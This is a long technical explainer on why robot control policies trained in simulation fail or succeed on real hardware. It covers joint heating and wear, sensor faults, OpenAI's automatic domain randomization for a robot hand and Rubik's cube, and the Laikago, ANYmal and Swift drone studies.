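A long run exposes a robot to more heat and wear than a typical laboratory trial. In 2021 the two-legged robot Cassie ran 5 km outdoors at Oregon State University with a controller trained in simulation. The university reported a time of just over 53 minutes, including resets after two falls. It attributed one fall to an overheated computer and the other to a command to take a turn too fast. Because the reported overheating was in the computer, that fall is not evidence that the leg dynamics had drifted outside the randomized range.

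Only 6 of 21 robots finished Beijing's first humanoid half-marathon in 2025, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). The winner, Tiangong, took 2 hours 40 minutes. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) adds that operators had to guide the robots throughout. The number of finishers doesn't show whether the other 15 stopped because of heat, empty batteries, broken parts or a control policy that failed to keep the robot balanced.

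A year later, more than 100 teams entered and Honor's robot Lightning won in 50 minutes 26 seconds. According to ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026), Lightning hit a barricade during the final sprint, fell, and finished after staff adjusted it. *Humanoid robots race past humans to set Beijing half-marathon record* (Jacobs, 2026) also describes the winner crashing into a railing near the finish.

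ABC Color's *Robots humanoides rebajan casi dos horas tiempo del año pasado* (2026) reports a fall by a different robot, a remotely controlled Honor machine that fell about 100 metres from the finish line and still finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds. There may have been two incidents, since Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) lists a fall and a collision involving separate robots. BGR also mentions a Unitree robot that left the course on a stretcher, but doesn't explain what had gone wrong with it.

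These reports cover the race but not how the controllers were trained, so none of the falls is a documented sim-to-real failure. A collision with a barrier could result from a navigation error, a late command from an operator or legs that no longer responded as expected. Joint temperatures and a log of the commands would help distinguish these causes.

The robot Tien Kung Omni won a 400-metre race at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, running with its hands held up near its face and finishing in 45.66 seconds. Its engineers had planned a human-style arm swing, but training in simulation produced this posture instead. In Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), the engineer Han Gang explains that swinging the arms quickly can overheat the shoulder joints and use too much energy for the robot to last the distance.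 He says the hips become the main concern in half-marathons.

Han's explanation does not require a simulator that tracks temperature. The heat produced in a motor's windings grows with the square of the current, and so roughly with the square of the torque. A reward that penalizes large torques can therefore discourage gaits that would overheat the joints. However, such a policy would still not have been trained on joints that are already hot and weak.

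### Why slow changes rarely show up in results

Laboratory trials are short. In OpenAI's re-run, the hand achieved 40 rotations across ten trials, at about 17 seconds per rotation, for a total of roughly 11 minutes of movement. That is long enough to show a large difference from the previous year, but too short to measure gradual wear during the trials.

Wear can also progress faster than tests on a single robot can detect it. Suppose a gripper's success rate falls from 80% to 75%. A four-in-five chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level requires about 1,100 grasps before the change and as many after it. The gripper that Ibarz and colleagues describe lost 5% within 800 grasps, so a researcher with one such robot would still be measuring its original performance after it had declined.

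Hardware changes also go unreported because of what researchers count as a result. A broken tendon usually stops the experiment for a repair, so it takes up laboratory time but doesn't add a low score to the results table. Videos of successful runs are similarly biased, because they rarely show how many attempts came before or how long the robot had rested.

News coverage favors records and accidents. Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026), about the August games, mentions both in its headline. A spectacular fall attracts attention whether a hot joint or a badly placed barrier caused it, while a robot that gradually slows down attracts less. Neither kind of coverage gives the hours run or the number of repairs, which are needed to calculate a failure rate.

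The problem extends beyond learned policies. In *Software Engineering for Robotics*, a report on a 2023 workshop, Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues (2024) name wear as a source of performance variation that is difficult to model. They write that field testing is still the gold standard because faults appear in the field even after extensive simulation.

Ibarz and colleagues recommend A/B testing, which compares two policies under the same conditions, as OpenAI's interleaved trials did. This removes the effect of wear from the comparison but doesn't measure it. To measure the effect of wear, a laboratory would have to keep one policy unchanged, run it at regular intervals and record every repair in between. OpenAI's original run and re-run provide two points in such a series, a year apart, with many repairs and upgrades between them.

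## What happens when sensors report things the simulator never produced?

A policy can fail even when the robot's body and surroundings match the simulator, because it chooses commands from measured joint angles, camera images or a state estimate rather than the robot's true state. If training never included a particular kind of sensor error, the policy has had no practice handling it.

### How a wrong reading moves the robot

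A wrong reading does its damage through the command that follows. Imagine a robot that corrects its balance 50 times a second. Left alone, its lean $x$ grows by 5% per step. The controller subtracts 15% of the measured lean $y$:

$$x_{t+1}=1.05\,x_t-0.15\,y_t$$

With perfect readings, $y$ equals $x$ and the lean shrinks by 10% per step. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how four sensor faults affect this robot.

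| Sensor fault | Effect on the lean |
|---|---|
| One reading is wrong by 10° | 1.5° in the opposite direction, shrinking by 10% per step |
| Independent random error at every step, standard deviation 1° | a wobble around upright, standard deviation 0.34° |
| Constant error of 1° | a steady lean of 1.5° in the opposite direction |
| Reading freezes at 1° for one second | upright after about 8 steps, then 20° in the opposite direction |

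The frozen reading causes by far the largest lean, although it is correct when it freezes. The controller keeps correcting the reported lean after the robot no longer has it, and each correction moves the robot further from the reported state. The error grows until the sensor recovers or the robot falls. The isolated 10-degree error does little harm because the next reading is correct.

Training a policy only with independent noise exposes it to a mild kind of error. The policy can learn to make small corrections and wait for the noise to average out, which is a poor response to a sensor that has stopped updating.

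### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Suppose a joint sensor has a constant offset of 1 degree and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Averaging $n$ readings divides the noise's standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$ but leaves the offset unchanged.

| Readings averaged | Remaining noise | Remaining offset | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00° | 1.00° | 1.41° |
| 10 | 0.32° | 1.00° | 1.05° |
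| 100 | 0.10° | 1.00° | 1.00° |

Averaging 100 readings instead of 10 barely helps. Averaging also adds to the delays that can already destabilize a policy. At 50 readings a second, the average of the last ten is about 90 milliseconds out of date.

A policy with memory faces the same limit, because a thousand readings from one sensor contain no sign of a constant offset. To detect it, the policy needs a second source of information, such as another sensor or the robot's response to a command.

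The usual definition of the reality gap can fail to capture how long a sensor error lasts. Aljalbout and colleagues define the perception part of the gap by comparing simulated and real readings one state at a time. Suppose a real sensor takes on a new random offset each time the robot starts up, while the simulator draws a new error from the same distribution at every step. Over many start-ups, any given reading has the same probability in both cases, so this part of the gap is zero. The robot can still behave very differently because the real error lasts for the whole run.

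Drift is an error that accumulates. A robot can estimate its position by adding up measured accelerations, but an accelerometer offset of only 0.1 m/s² produces a position error of 5 centimetres after one second and 5 metres after ten. Independent noise of a fixed size doesn't reproduce this growth.

Other errors depend on what the robot is doing. OpenAI's team modeled one in 2018 by shifting the tracking lights on the simulated fingertips by random offsets with a standard deviation of 3 mm. A misplaced light moves with the finger, so the direction of the error changes as the finger turns.

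Simulated sensor readings can also be wrong when a foot hits the ground. If a foot moving at 1 m/s stops within 1 millisecond, its average deceleration is 1,000 m/s², about 100 times gravity. A simulator that stops the foot over one 5-millisecond step produces only 200 m/s². The real shock recurs at the same point in every stride and can disturb an accelerometer that the robot uses to estimate its tilt. This calculation isn't evidence that such shocks have caused a particular policy to fail.

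### Why OpenAI withheld the hand's own sensors

Researchers can avoid sensor errors that the simulator cannot reproduce by withholding the sensor's readings from the policy. The robot hand that OpenAI used in 2018 had touch sensors in its fingertips and angle sensors in its joints. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the policy readings from neither, only the fingertip positions, the object's position and the rotation still needed to reach the target.

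Each touch sensor measures the pressure of fluid in a small balloon inside the fingertip. The pressure rises when the finger presses on something, but it also depends on the temperature, the atmospheric pressure and the shape of the contact. A simulator can easily determine whether a finger is touching the block, but predicting the sensor's reading is much harder. The team judged that the sensor's errors would be difficult to model.

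The joint sensors were noisy and hard to calibrate. They used a magnetic field to measure each joint's angle, and the team converted the measurements to degrees using three to five reference points per joint. The policy did not receive these angles, but the low-level controller needed them to move the fingers.

The team limited the effect of calibration errors by having the policy command changes in angle. Let $q_0$ be the true joint angle when the policy issues a command, $a$ the requested change, $q$ the current angle and $b$ a constant sensor offset. The controller then acts on the error

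$$(q_0+b+a)-(q+b)=q_0+a-q$$

A constant sensor offset of $b$ degrees cancels when the policy outputs a change relative to the measured joint angle. If the policy outputs an absolute angle, the joint settles $b$ degrees away from it. The cancellation is incomplete if the offset varies with the joint's angle, and it fails near the limits of the joint's range, where the controller clips the target.

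Because the policy did not receive the hand's touch or joint readings, the team located the fingertips with 16 motion-capture cameras around the hand, which tied the system to a laboratory. The policy also had to infer how hard it was gripping from how the fingers and block moved. Withholding the readings was a reasonable engineering judgement, but the team did not publish an experiment comparing this policy with one that received them.

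The policy also worked with the camera-based estimate of the block's pose, although Andrychowicz and colleagues note that the estimate's error was larger than the noise used in training. This is limited evidence of robustness beyond the training range, because the error may have exceeded the noise only slightly. The two position errors used in training had a combined standard deviation of about 5.1 mm along each axis, or an average distance of 8.1 mm in three dimensions. The average position error on real images was 9.3 mm, which is only 1.2 mm more if it is also a three-dimensional distance. The average rotation error of 5 degrees was within the training noise.

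### A vision model that failed on real images

In 2019 OpenAI's robot hand manipulated a Rubik's cube, with a neural network estimating the cube's position and orientation from three camera images. Akkaya and colleagues trained this network only on simulated images, one version with randomized lighting, colours and camera settings and another without randomization. They ran each version three times and published the best result.

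| Average error | Randomized, simulated images | Randomized, real images | Not randomized, simulated images | Not randomized, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 6.52° | 7.81° | 3.95° | 128.83° |
| Position | 2.63 mm | 6.47 mm | 2.97 mm | 69.40 mm |
| Angle of the top face | 11.95° | 15.92° | 8.56° | 85.33° |

Without randomization, the network estimated the real cube's orientation no better than random guessing. A uniformly random guess would be wrong by 126.5 degrees on average, or by 90 degrees for the top face, which is close to the network's measured error of 85.33 degrees.

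The simulated results did not predict the failure. On simulated images, the network that later proved useless was more accurate than the other on two of the three measures, including orientation, so a team choosing by simulated orientation error would have picked it.

The comparison tests only the vision network, not a hand controlled by its output. But a policy given a nearly random orientation will command the wrong rotation, however accurately the simulator models the fingers. Adding a few degrees of noise to a policy's observations during training also does not prepare it for an estimate that is wrong by more than 90 degrees.

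Even a good vision network can produce a persistent error. The cube's faces can turn independently, and for faces that the hand might hide, the network estimated the angle only to within an unknown number of quarter turns, so separate software had to count them. If it missed one, its estimate for that face stayed 90 degrees off. The team cut a corner from each centre sticker so that a single image could reveal the full angle of the top face, which let the software correct a miscounted face whenever it came to the top.

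In many experiments, the team used a cube with built-in sensors to measure the face angles instead of estimating them from images. The sensors had an average error of 5.9 degrees. The team reset the readings before each trial so that errors would not accumulate across trials.

### Snow, shiny floors and foam blocks

Walking robots meet a wider variety of surfaces than a laboratory hand does. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested ANYmal with a policy that used both joint sensing and a terrain map. The robot built the map from a laser scanner or depth cameras, and the policy read the ground height around each foot.

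The map failed in several ways outdoors and underground:

| Situation | Error in the terrain map |
|---|---|
| Reflective metal floor | a trench where the floor is flat |
| Snow, seen by stereo cameras | no ground at all |
| Deep snow or soft vegetation | solid ground at the top of the soft layer |
| Overhanging branches | tall obstacles |
| Slipping feet | terrain in the wrong place |
| Ground hidden behind a step | missing areas |

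Stereo cameras measure depth by matching details between two images, and snow has too few details to match. Slipping corrupts the map because the robot estimates its own movement partly by assuming that its feet stay where they land. When a foot slides, the estimate drifts, and the robot adds new measurements to the map in the wrong places.

None of these errors resembles independent noise. A false trench, for example, stays in the map as the robot approaches, so a policy that relies on the map will make the robot step down where there is no hole.

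Miki and colleagues added noise, constant errors and gaps to the simulated maps. They trained a teacher policy with perfect knowledge of the terrain, then trained a second policy to imitate it using only the faulty maps and the robot's joint and body sensors. The second policy has a memory and learns how much weight to give the map. When the map doesn't match the ground under the legs, the policy can rely on the joint and body sensors instead.

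In one test, the robot walked towards a foam block that looked solid but could not support its weight. The sensors mapped the top of the foam as ground, and the robot prepared to step onto it. According to *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022), the policy's internal estimate of the terrain changed to show solid ground beneath the foam after a foot went through it. This method requires a robot that can survive a bad step, because the policy corrects its estimate only afterwards.

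Miki and colleagues report no falls in any of their deployments, which included a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike. The robot finished the hike in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's estimate for people, and stopped only for a battery change and a detached shoe. This is strong evidence that the policy coped with common map failures, but it doesn't give a failure rate for each kind. For example, if the robot had crossed 30 reflective floors without falling, the true risk of a fall could still be as high as 10% per floor.

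Falling back on joint sensing also makes the robot less capable. In the team's comparison, an earlier policy with no map walked at 0.6 m/s on flat ground and began to fail often at 20-centimetre steps. The new policy, with a working map, walked at 1.2 m/s and reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres. A robot that loses its map in front of a 30-centimetre step may therefore stay upright but fail to climb it.

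Training the policy on maps with large, lasting errors was enough, whatever caused them, so the designers did not need to simulate snow or polished metal. But they had anticipated that the map might be wrong, and the fallback depends on working joint and body sensors. The published trials do not show what the policy would do if those sensors froze or developed a large offset.

### Swift's learned sensor errors

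A racing drone can't check its map by touching the ground, as a legged robot can, and a bad position estimate can send it into a gate within a fraction of a second. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built a drone called Swift that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Swift estimates its motion from a camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. At high speed, motion blur makes the camera lose track of visual details, so the position estimate drifts.

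Swift corrects part of this drift by recognizing the corners of the racing gates. It has a map of the track, so each gate it sees gives it an independent measurement of its position. A filter uses these measurements to estimate the accumulated drift and subtract it. The training reward also encourages the policy to keep the next gate in view, because the direction the drone chooses affects how well it can then measure its position.

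The team then measured the remaining errors by recording about 50 seconds of real flight and comparing Swift's estimates with motion capture. They fitted a statistical model to the errors in position, velocity and orientation. The model generates errors that persist and change smoothly over time, as the real ones do. The team added these simulated errors to the simulator, along with a correction for the drone's dynamics, and trained the policy further.

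They also compared Swift with three other methods in simulation, including a policy trained with randomized observations and dynamics. All four finished the track under ideal conditions. The other three never completed a lap once the simulator used either the measured sensor errors or more realistic aerodynamics, while Swift succeeded in every setting. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because only Swift had trained on real flight data. When they gave the other methods the same model of sensor errors, all three got further around the track, but only Swift finished it reliably.

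The test still favours Swift, because the errors came from the same kind of model that Swift had trained on. The test shows that the shape of the noise matters, but the real races are better evidence that the model resembled reality.

Fitting the model to one track also ties the policy to that track. Kaufmann and colleagues say Swift's perception system relies on the surroundings looking as they did during training and can fail if they don't. A change in lighting could cause such a failure. The researchers propose collecting data under more varied conditions. Human pilots cope with changes in their surroundings. They can also carry on after a crash if the drone still flies, which Swift was not trained to do.

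Swift lost ten races, four of them by hitting a gate. A wrong position estimate or an overly tight turn could cause such a collision, and the published tally doesn't separate the two.

### Depth cameras on falling humanoids

Researchers have recently trained policies on more realistic camera faults. In *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught a Unitree G1 with a head-mounted depth camera to limit the damage from a fall and stand up again. During a fall, the camera turns quickly and the robot's limbs can block its view, so they trained with missing image patches and frames, simulated obstructions, distorted depth values and small shifts in the camera's position.

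They compared this policy with one trained without a camera. A simulated trial counted as a stable success if the robot stood up within 7.5 seconds and did not fall again.

| Simulated task | With depth camera | Without camera |
|---|---|---|
| Standing up | 88.7% | 60.9% |
| Recovering from a fall | 90.5% | 71.2% |

On flat ground, the real robot usually recovered with either policy. The camera helped more on stones, around a box and in diagonal falls towards stairs, where the robot without it sometimes stood up only after an unsafe upper-body collision. Each policy had only five trials per setting, so even five successes against two would be weak evidence of a difference.

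These results show that a camera helps when its faults resemble those in training. The published comparisons do not include a policy trained on clean depth images, so it is unclear how much the simulated faults contributed.

The figures for the policy without a camera also don't predict what happens when a camera fails, because that policy learned to manage without images. A policy that normally relies on images might do worse when they are wrong. The team could test this by running the camera-trained policy with the camera's lens covered, then on a reflective floor that produces false depths, and comparing both results with those of the policy that never had a camera.

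## Does randomizing more widely cover what was left out?

The policies that coped with faulty maps and missing images had trained on similar faults, which their designers had thought to simulate. Varying the simulator widely enough might reduce the need for such foresight by making a policy adaptable enough to handle a real robot even where the simulator is wrong. The best evidence for this idea is OpenAI's 2019 work on its robot hand. However, in a 2020 study of a four-legged robot, broad randomization made little difference and sometimes did harm.

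### How automatic domain randomization works

In 2018 OpenAI's engineers set the hand's ranges themselves, which took a lot of tuning and repeated tests on the robot. Akkaya and colleagues replaced this work with automatic domain randomization (ADR), an algorithm that widens each range as the policy improves. Training starts with every parameter fixed at its calibrated value, so all the simulated hands are identical. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

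1. Pick one parameter at random, and one end of its current range.
2. Set the parameter to exactly that value, draw all the others from their ranges, run the policy for an episode and count the goals it reaches.
3. After 240 episodes at the same end, average the counts. If the average is 20 or more, move that end outwards by one step. If it is 10 or less, move it inwards. Otherwise leave it alone.

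Half of the episodes are boundary tests of this kind, and the policy learns from them too. This partly corrects ordinary randomization's tendency to neglect difficult corners of the range, because the range doesn't widen at an end where the policy fails.

For the Rubik's cube task, ADR widens the friction range in small steps. The simulator multiplies the default sliding friction by $e^{\lambda}$, and ADR moves the limits of $\lambda$ by 0.02 at a time, so each widening raises the upper friction limit by about 2%. Reaching 1.3 times the default, the upper limit of the 2018 range, takes 13 widenings and at least 3,120 episodes at that one boundary.

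To measure the overall width of the ranges, the team used entropy:

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\big(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of randomized parameters, and $\phi_i^{L}$ and $\phi_i^{H}$ are the lower and upper ends of the range for parameter $i$. If every range doubles in width, the entropy rises by 0.69. Because the entropy is an average, it can also rise while some ranges stay narrow.

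The final ranges for the block task were much wider than the ones the engineers had chosen. The multiples in the last column compare the ends of each range with the average block.

| Quantity | Set by hand, 2018 | Reached by ADR, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Block size | ×0.95 to ×1.05 | ×0.84 to ×1.16 |
| Block mass | ×0.5 to ×1.5 | ×0.29 to ×2.3 |
| Gravity | each component shifted, standard deviation 0.4 m/s² | total strength 6 to 14 m/s² |

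ADR shifts gravity by up to about 4 m/s² in any direction, so the 12-degree tilt that was practically outside the 2018 range is well inside ADR's range. Widening the range works for a parametric mismatch like this one, and the designer does not need to know the real value.

### Results on the block

Akkaya and colleagues tested each policy on the block-turning task ten times on the real hand. They also ran each policy 500 times in simulation with the manually set randomization ranges.

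| Training | Time | Entropy | Mean in simulation | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | 13.8 days | −0.35 at most | 42.5 | 1 |
| ADR, early | 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 0.5 |
| ADR, middle | 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 2 |
| ADR, late | 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 11.5 |
| ADR, long run | not stated | 0.31 | 45.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, longest run | not stated | 0.39 | 46.7 | 42 |

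The fairest comparison is between the two policies that trained for 13.8 days with the same network and computing power. The ADR policy's ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide on average as the hand-set ones. In simulation, the policy with hand-set ranges did slightly better, as expected on the ranges it had trained with. On the real hand, the ADR policy did better in 88 of 100 pairs of trials, well above the 77 needed for significance. It also took less time per target, 4.5 seconds compared with 31.7.

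The other rows are harder to interpret. The early, middle and late policies are snapshots of one training run, so the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer. The two long runs also used more computing power.

Even the equal-time comparison changed more than the width of the randomization ranges. The hand-set policy used the 2018 list of randomized effects, while ADR also randomized static friction in the joints, which the 2018 simulator had modelled but not varied, and added a new kind of random disturbance. Some of the rise from 1 to 11.5 may therefore come from these additions rather than from wider ranges. Running ADR with only the 2018 list would separate the two explanations.

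The longest run's median of 42 is more than three times the 2018 record of 13, but the trials varied so much that the newer policy beats the older one in only 71.5 of 100 pairs of trials. The hardware also changed between the two results. The evidence that ADR beats manually set ranges on the same robot hand is much stronger than the evidence that it beat OpenAI's earlier best.

The team also trained policies from scratch without gradual expansion, fixing the ranges for each at one of four widths ADR had reached. The policies learned more slowly when the ranges were wider. The team compared these policies only in simulation, so it is unclear whether gradual widening improves transfer or just saves training time.

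ADR helped the robot hand's vision network less. On real images of the Rubik's cube, it reduced the orientation error from 7.8 to 7.5 degrees and the position error from 6.5 to 6.2 mm. The manually set visual ranges had already produced a usable network, so ADR had less to improve.

### Solving a Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube was a harder test of the idea because the team did not believe it could simulate one accurately. The pieces of a real cube press against each other and flex slightly, and a misaligned face stops neighbouring faces from turning. The simulated cube had 26 rigid pieces, and the engineers matched its friction and other dynamics to a real cube only roughly. They had to bevel the edges of the pieces by 1.4 mm, because the cube locked too easily with sharp edges.

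An existing program computed the moves, and the policy had to carry them out. In each trial, the hand started with a solved cube and applied a fixed scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube from that scramble. The scramble took 43 steps, made up of 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips that brought a different face to the top. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent more than 128 seconds on one step. Cameras located the cube in every trial, but in most trials the face angles came from sensors in the cube.

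| Training | Source of face angles | Median steps | At least half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | sensors | 2 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, two weeks | sensors | 3 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, months | sensors | 12.5 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, longest run | sensors | 22 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Same policy | cameras | 10.5 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

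The best policy completed the full scramble in 20% of trials with the sensor-equipped cube and in none with vision alone. The policy and its training ranges were the same, so the drop comes from less accurate estimates of the cube's face angles.

After two weeks of training, ADR was hardly better than the hand-set ranges. It did better in 65 of 100 pairs, which could easily be chance. The good results came after months of training, during which the team also improved the simulator, the network and ADR itself. Across all this work, the policies had about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The last two ADR policies had almost identical entropies, 0.467 and 0.479, so the width of their ranges cannot explain much of the difference between their medians of 12.5 and 22.

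Still, a policy trained only in simulation twice completed a 43-step task with a real cube, even though the simulated cube was only a rough model of it. The 2018 randomization ranges no longer worked on the hand it used. Transfer therefore does not require exact calibration of every part.

### What the algorithm cannot widen

ADR sets how widely each parameter varies, but Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot randomize an effect the simulator does not model. If a simulated joint lacks static friction, for example, widening its damping range will not make it stick. The engineers had to add the missing finger tendon to the simulated hand before ADR could vary the tendon's stiffness.

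The algorithm also gets no information from the real robot during training. A range stops growing when the policy starts to fail at its edge, so its final width depends on how hard the task becomes there. If heavy blocks are difficult to hold, the mass range stops early, even if the real block is heavier still. If a parameter hardly affects the task, its range can expand far beyond anything a real robot would encounter.

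### Can random disturbances stand in for missing physics?

Another way to prepare for unknown effects is to disturb the simulated robot without modelling a cause. The simplest disturbance is a random push, which trains a policy to recover from unexpected positions, whatever the cause. Most missing effects, however, vary systematically with the robot's motion, unlike random pushes.

Random pushes, for example, are a poor substitute for delay in training. Late feedback adds energy to every swing of an oscillating joint, whereas a random push is as likely to oppose a given swing as to help it. Training with pushes may even make the problem worse, because it favours the strong, fast corrections that destabilize a robot with delayed feedback.

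Akkaya and colleagues used a more structured disturbance. At the start of each episode, the simulator creates a small neural network with random weights. This network reads the positions of the fingertips and the cube and outputs commands of its own, which the simulator mixes with the policy's:

$$a_t=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{random}}$$

ADR sets how large $\alpha$ can become. Similar networks apply forces and torques to the object. The weights stay fixed for the episode, so the same position always produces the same disturbance. The disturbance can resemble a rough spot on the palm or a joint that sticks at one angle, and a policy with memory can learn to expect it.

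But such a network has no memory, so it cannot reproduce effects that depend on the past, such as delay, backlash or motor heating. A force that depends only on a joint's position also removes on the return swing whatever energy it added on the way out, so it cannot add net energy to an oscillation of that joint the way a delay does.

A third option is to train an adversary, a second policy that earns reward when the first one fails. It can time a push for the moment when the robot is least stable. An adversary with memory and full control of the commands could in principle imitate a delay by holding back each command. But the adversary is rewarded for any disturbance that makes the first policy fail, whether or not it resembles anything on the real robot.

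OpenAI's team tested disturbances from trained adversaries, with and without memory, and from random networks. The random networks worked best, which the team attributes to their greater variety. The team measured transfer from one simulator setting to another and did not repeat the comparison on the physical hand.

Results on real robots are mixed. For the Minitaur quadruped, random pushes did not compensate for a simulator with ideal motors and no delay. But Eugene Valassakis and others at Imperial College London reported in 2020 that injecting random forces worked as well on several real tasks as randomizing the simulator's parameters. Luigi Campanaro and others at Oxford later trained walking policies for two quadrupeds by applying random forces and an offset in each actuator that stayed constant for an episode. The offset imitates persistent errors, which independent forces cannot do.

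These findings are compatible. Random forces can match parameter randomization when the real errors are small enough for a generally robust policy to tolerate, but Minitaur had a large delay that the random forces did not reproduce.

### Laikago: transfer without randomization

The strongest evidence against routine randomization comes from Laikago, a quadruped made by Unitree with 12 motorized joints. Peng and others had found that policies for this robot needed further adaptation on the hardware, even after training with randomized dynamics. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained policies for the same kinds of gait with no dynamics randomization at all, and the real robot trotted and paced without any adaptation. (In a pace, the two legs on the same side swing together.)

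The team then made conditions harder until the robot could no longer stay balanced for ten seconds. The real robot trotted with 10 kg of added mass and paced with 8 kg. In both gaits, it tolerated an artificial delay of 16 milliseconds, compared with its normal delay of under 4 milliseconds. Policies trained on a single simulated robot therefore already had a wide margin for error.

The simulator overestimated some of these margins. It predicted that the pacing robot could carry 20 kg and that both gaits could climb slopes of at least 11 degrees, but the real robot climbed slopes of only 4 degrees. The real figures are less certain than the simulated ones because the team tested one policy per gait on the hardware, while the simulated figures average three policies.

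Xie and colleagues tested two design differences that might explain why the earlier policies had failed. The earlier policies did not receive an estimate of the body's velocity, and their joint controllers were stiffer, with a gain of 220 N·m/rad instead of 40. The team reproduced each choice separately, using a gain of 160 because 220 could make their robot unstable. They trained each version with and without randomized mass, inertia, controller gain and delay. The tolerances in the table come from simulation.

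| Policy | Randomized | Added mass | Delay | Sideways push | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, standard design | no | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | works |
| Pace, no body velocity | no | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | fails |
| Pace, no body velocity | yes | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | fails |
| Trot, standard design | no | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | works |
| Trot, stiff joints | no | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | fails |
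| Trot, stiff joints | yes | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | fails |

Without the velocity estimate, the pacing robot could not control its sideways motion and often fell. The policy had no memory, so it responded only to its current readings. If a robot drifting left and a robot drifting right have nearly the same joint angles and tilt, the policy gives both nearly the same command, and widening the mass range does not help it distinguish them. Xie and colleagues also trained this version with sideways pushes, and it failed on the robot in much the same way.

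The stiff joints caused a different problem. If the ground stops a joint 0.1 radians short of its target, the soft controller outputs 4 N·m and the stiff one 16 N·m. A small error in footstep timing therefore produces four times as much torque with the stiff controller. The real robot sometimes kicked a foot backwards because the policy was already moving it as if it were on the ground.

Randomization made the policies tolerate more than twice as much delay in simulation, but they generally could not carry as much added mass or withstand as strong a push. The robot's delay was already too short to matter, so the extra tolerance was unnecessary.

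Targeted randomization worked well when delay was a real problem. Xie and colleagues trained another policy with only the delay randomized, between 0 and 20 milliseconds. It tolerated 32 milliseconds of delay, up from 17, both in simulation and on the robot. They conclude that designers should first find out which errors a policy is sensitive to, then randomize only those.

### The cost of a wide range

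Randomizing everything also made Laikago slower. Even with the standard design, its top trotting speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the hardware.

A simple calculation shows why a policy without memory has to give something up. Suppose a robot slides a puck towards a target 1 metre away. The puck travels a distance

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is its launch speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ gravity. A launch speed that is right for a coefficient of 0.5 sends the puck between 0.83 and 1.25 metres if friction varies from 0.4 to 0.6. If friction varies from 0.2 to 0.8, the puck stops anywhere between 0.63 and 2.5 metres. No single launch speed is accurate across the wider range. A policy that remembers the first slide can work out the friction and correct the second.

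When overshooting is worse than falling short, the best compromise is also cautious. A puck that must not slide off the table has to start slowly enough for the slipperiest surface in the range. A walking robot that loses most of its reward when it falls faces a similar choice about speed.

Randomizing over a wider range can also leave less training for the difficult settings. In *Active Domain Randomization* (2019), Mehta, Diaz and colleagues trained policies to land a simulated spacecraft whose engine strength varied from 8 to 20. Weak engines make landing harder. A policy trained on the whole range spent only a quarter of its training on strengths from 8 to 11, and it failed with weak engines. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did well across the whole range.

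Mehta and colleagues train a second program to look for simulator settings in which the policy behaves differently than in a reference simulation, and to sample those settings more often. Their method generalized better than uniform sampling in several simulated tasks, and they also report more consistent behaviour on real robots. But the program searches only within ranges set by a designer.

Kovalev and colleagues repeated the warning about width in 2026, writing that nothing guarantees that a real robot's dynamics lie inside the randomized ranges, and that overly broad ranges can slow training and make policies too cautious. They took this from earlier studies and did not measure it on their own robot. Results with fitted actuator models from 2025 and 2026 support the Laikago finding more directly. Quadrupeds such as ANYmal and a robot that plays a tabletop game worked without dynamics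 randomization once engineers had modelled their motors well. These robots therefore didn't need broad randomization, but the results don't measure how much too much of it would have hurt their performance.

### Why the hand and the quadruped gave different answers

Wider randomization ranges had more to correct on the hand than on Laikago because the hand's simulator had more errors that affected performance. The hand had tendons, backlash and a changing physical setup, and it had to keep a loose object from falling. Laikago's task was steady walking, and its delay was far below what its policies could tolerate.

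Memory probably also explains part of the difference. Laikago's policies had to use one way of walking for every mass and delay in the range, while OpenAI's network could adjust to how the object moved. Akkaya and colleagues expected wide ranges to encourage this, because a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for every simulated hand. They found some evidence for it by training another network to predict, from the policy's memory alone, whether the simulated block was larger or smaller than average. It was right 68% of the time for the narrowest ADR ranges and 83% for the widest of the four they tested. The policies with wider ranges had also received more training, so the comparison doesn't show that width alone improved the memory.

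The training also differed. Xie and colleagues trained a small network for six to eight hours on one graphics card, with ranges fixed from the start. OpenAI trained a much larger one for weeks or months and widened its ranges gradually. Laikago's randomized policies might have been less cautious with a memory and longer training. Adding both while keeping the robot and ranges the same would test this.

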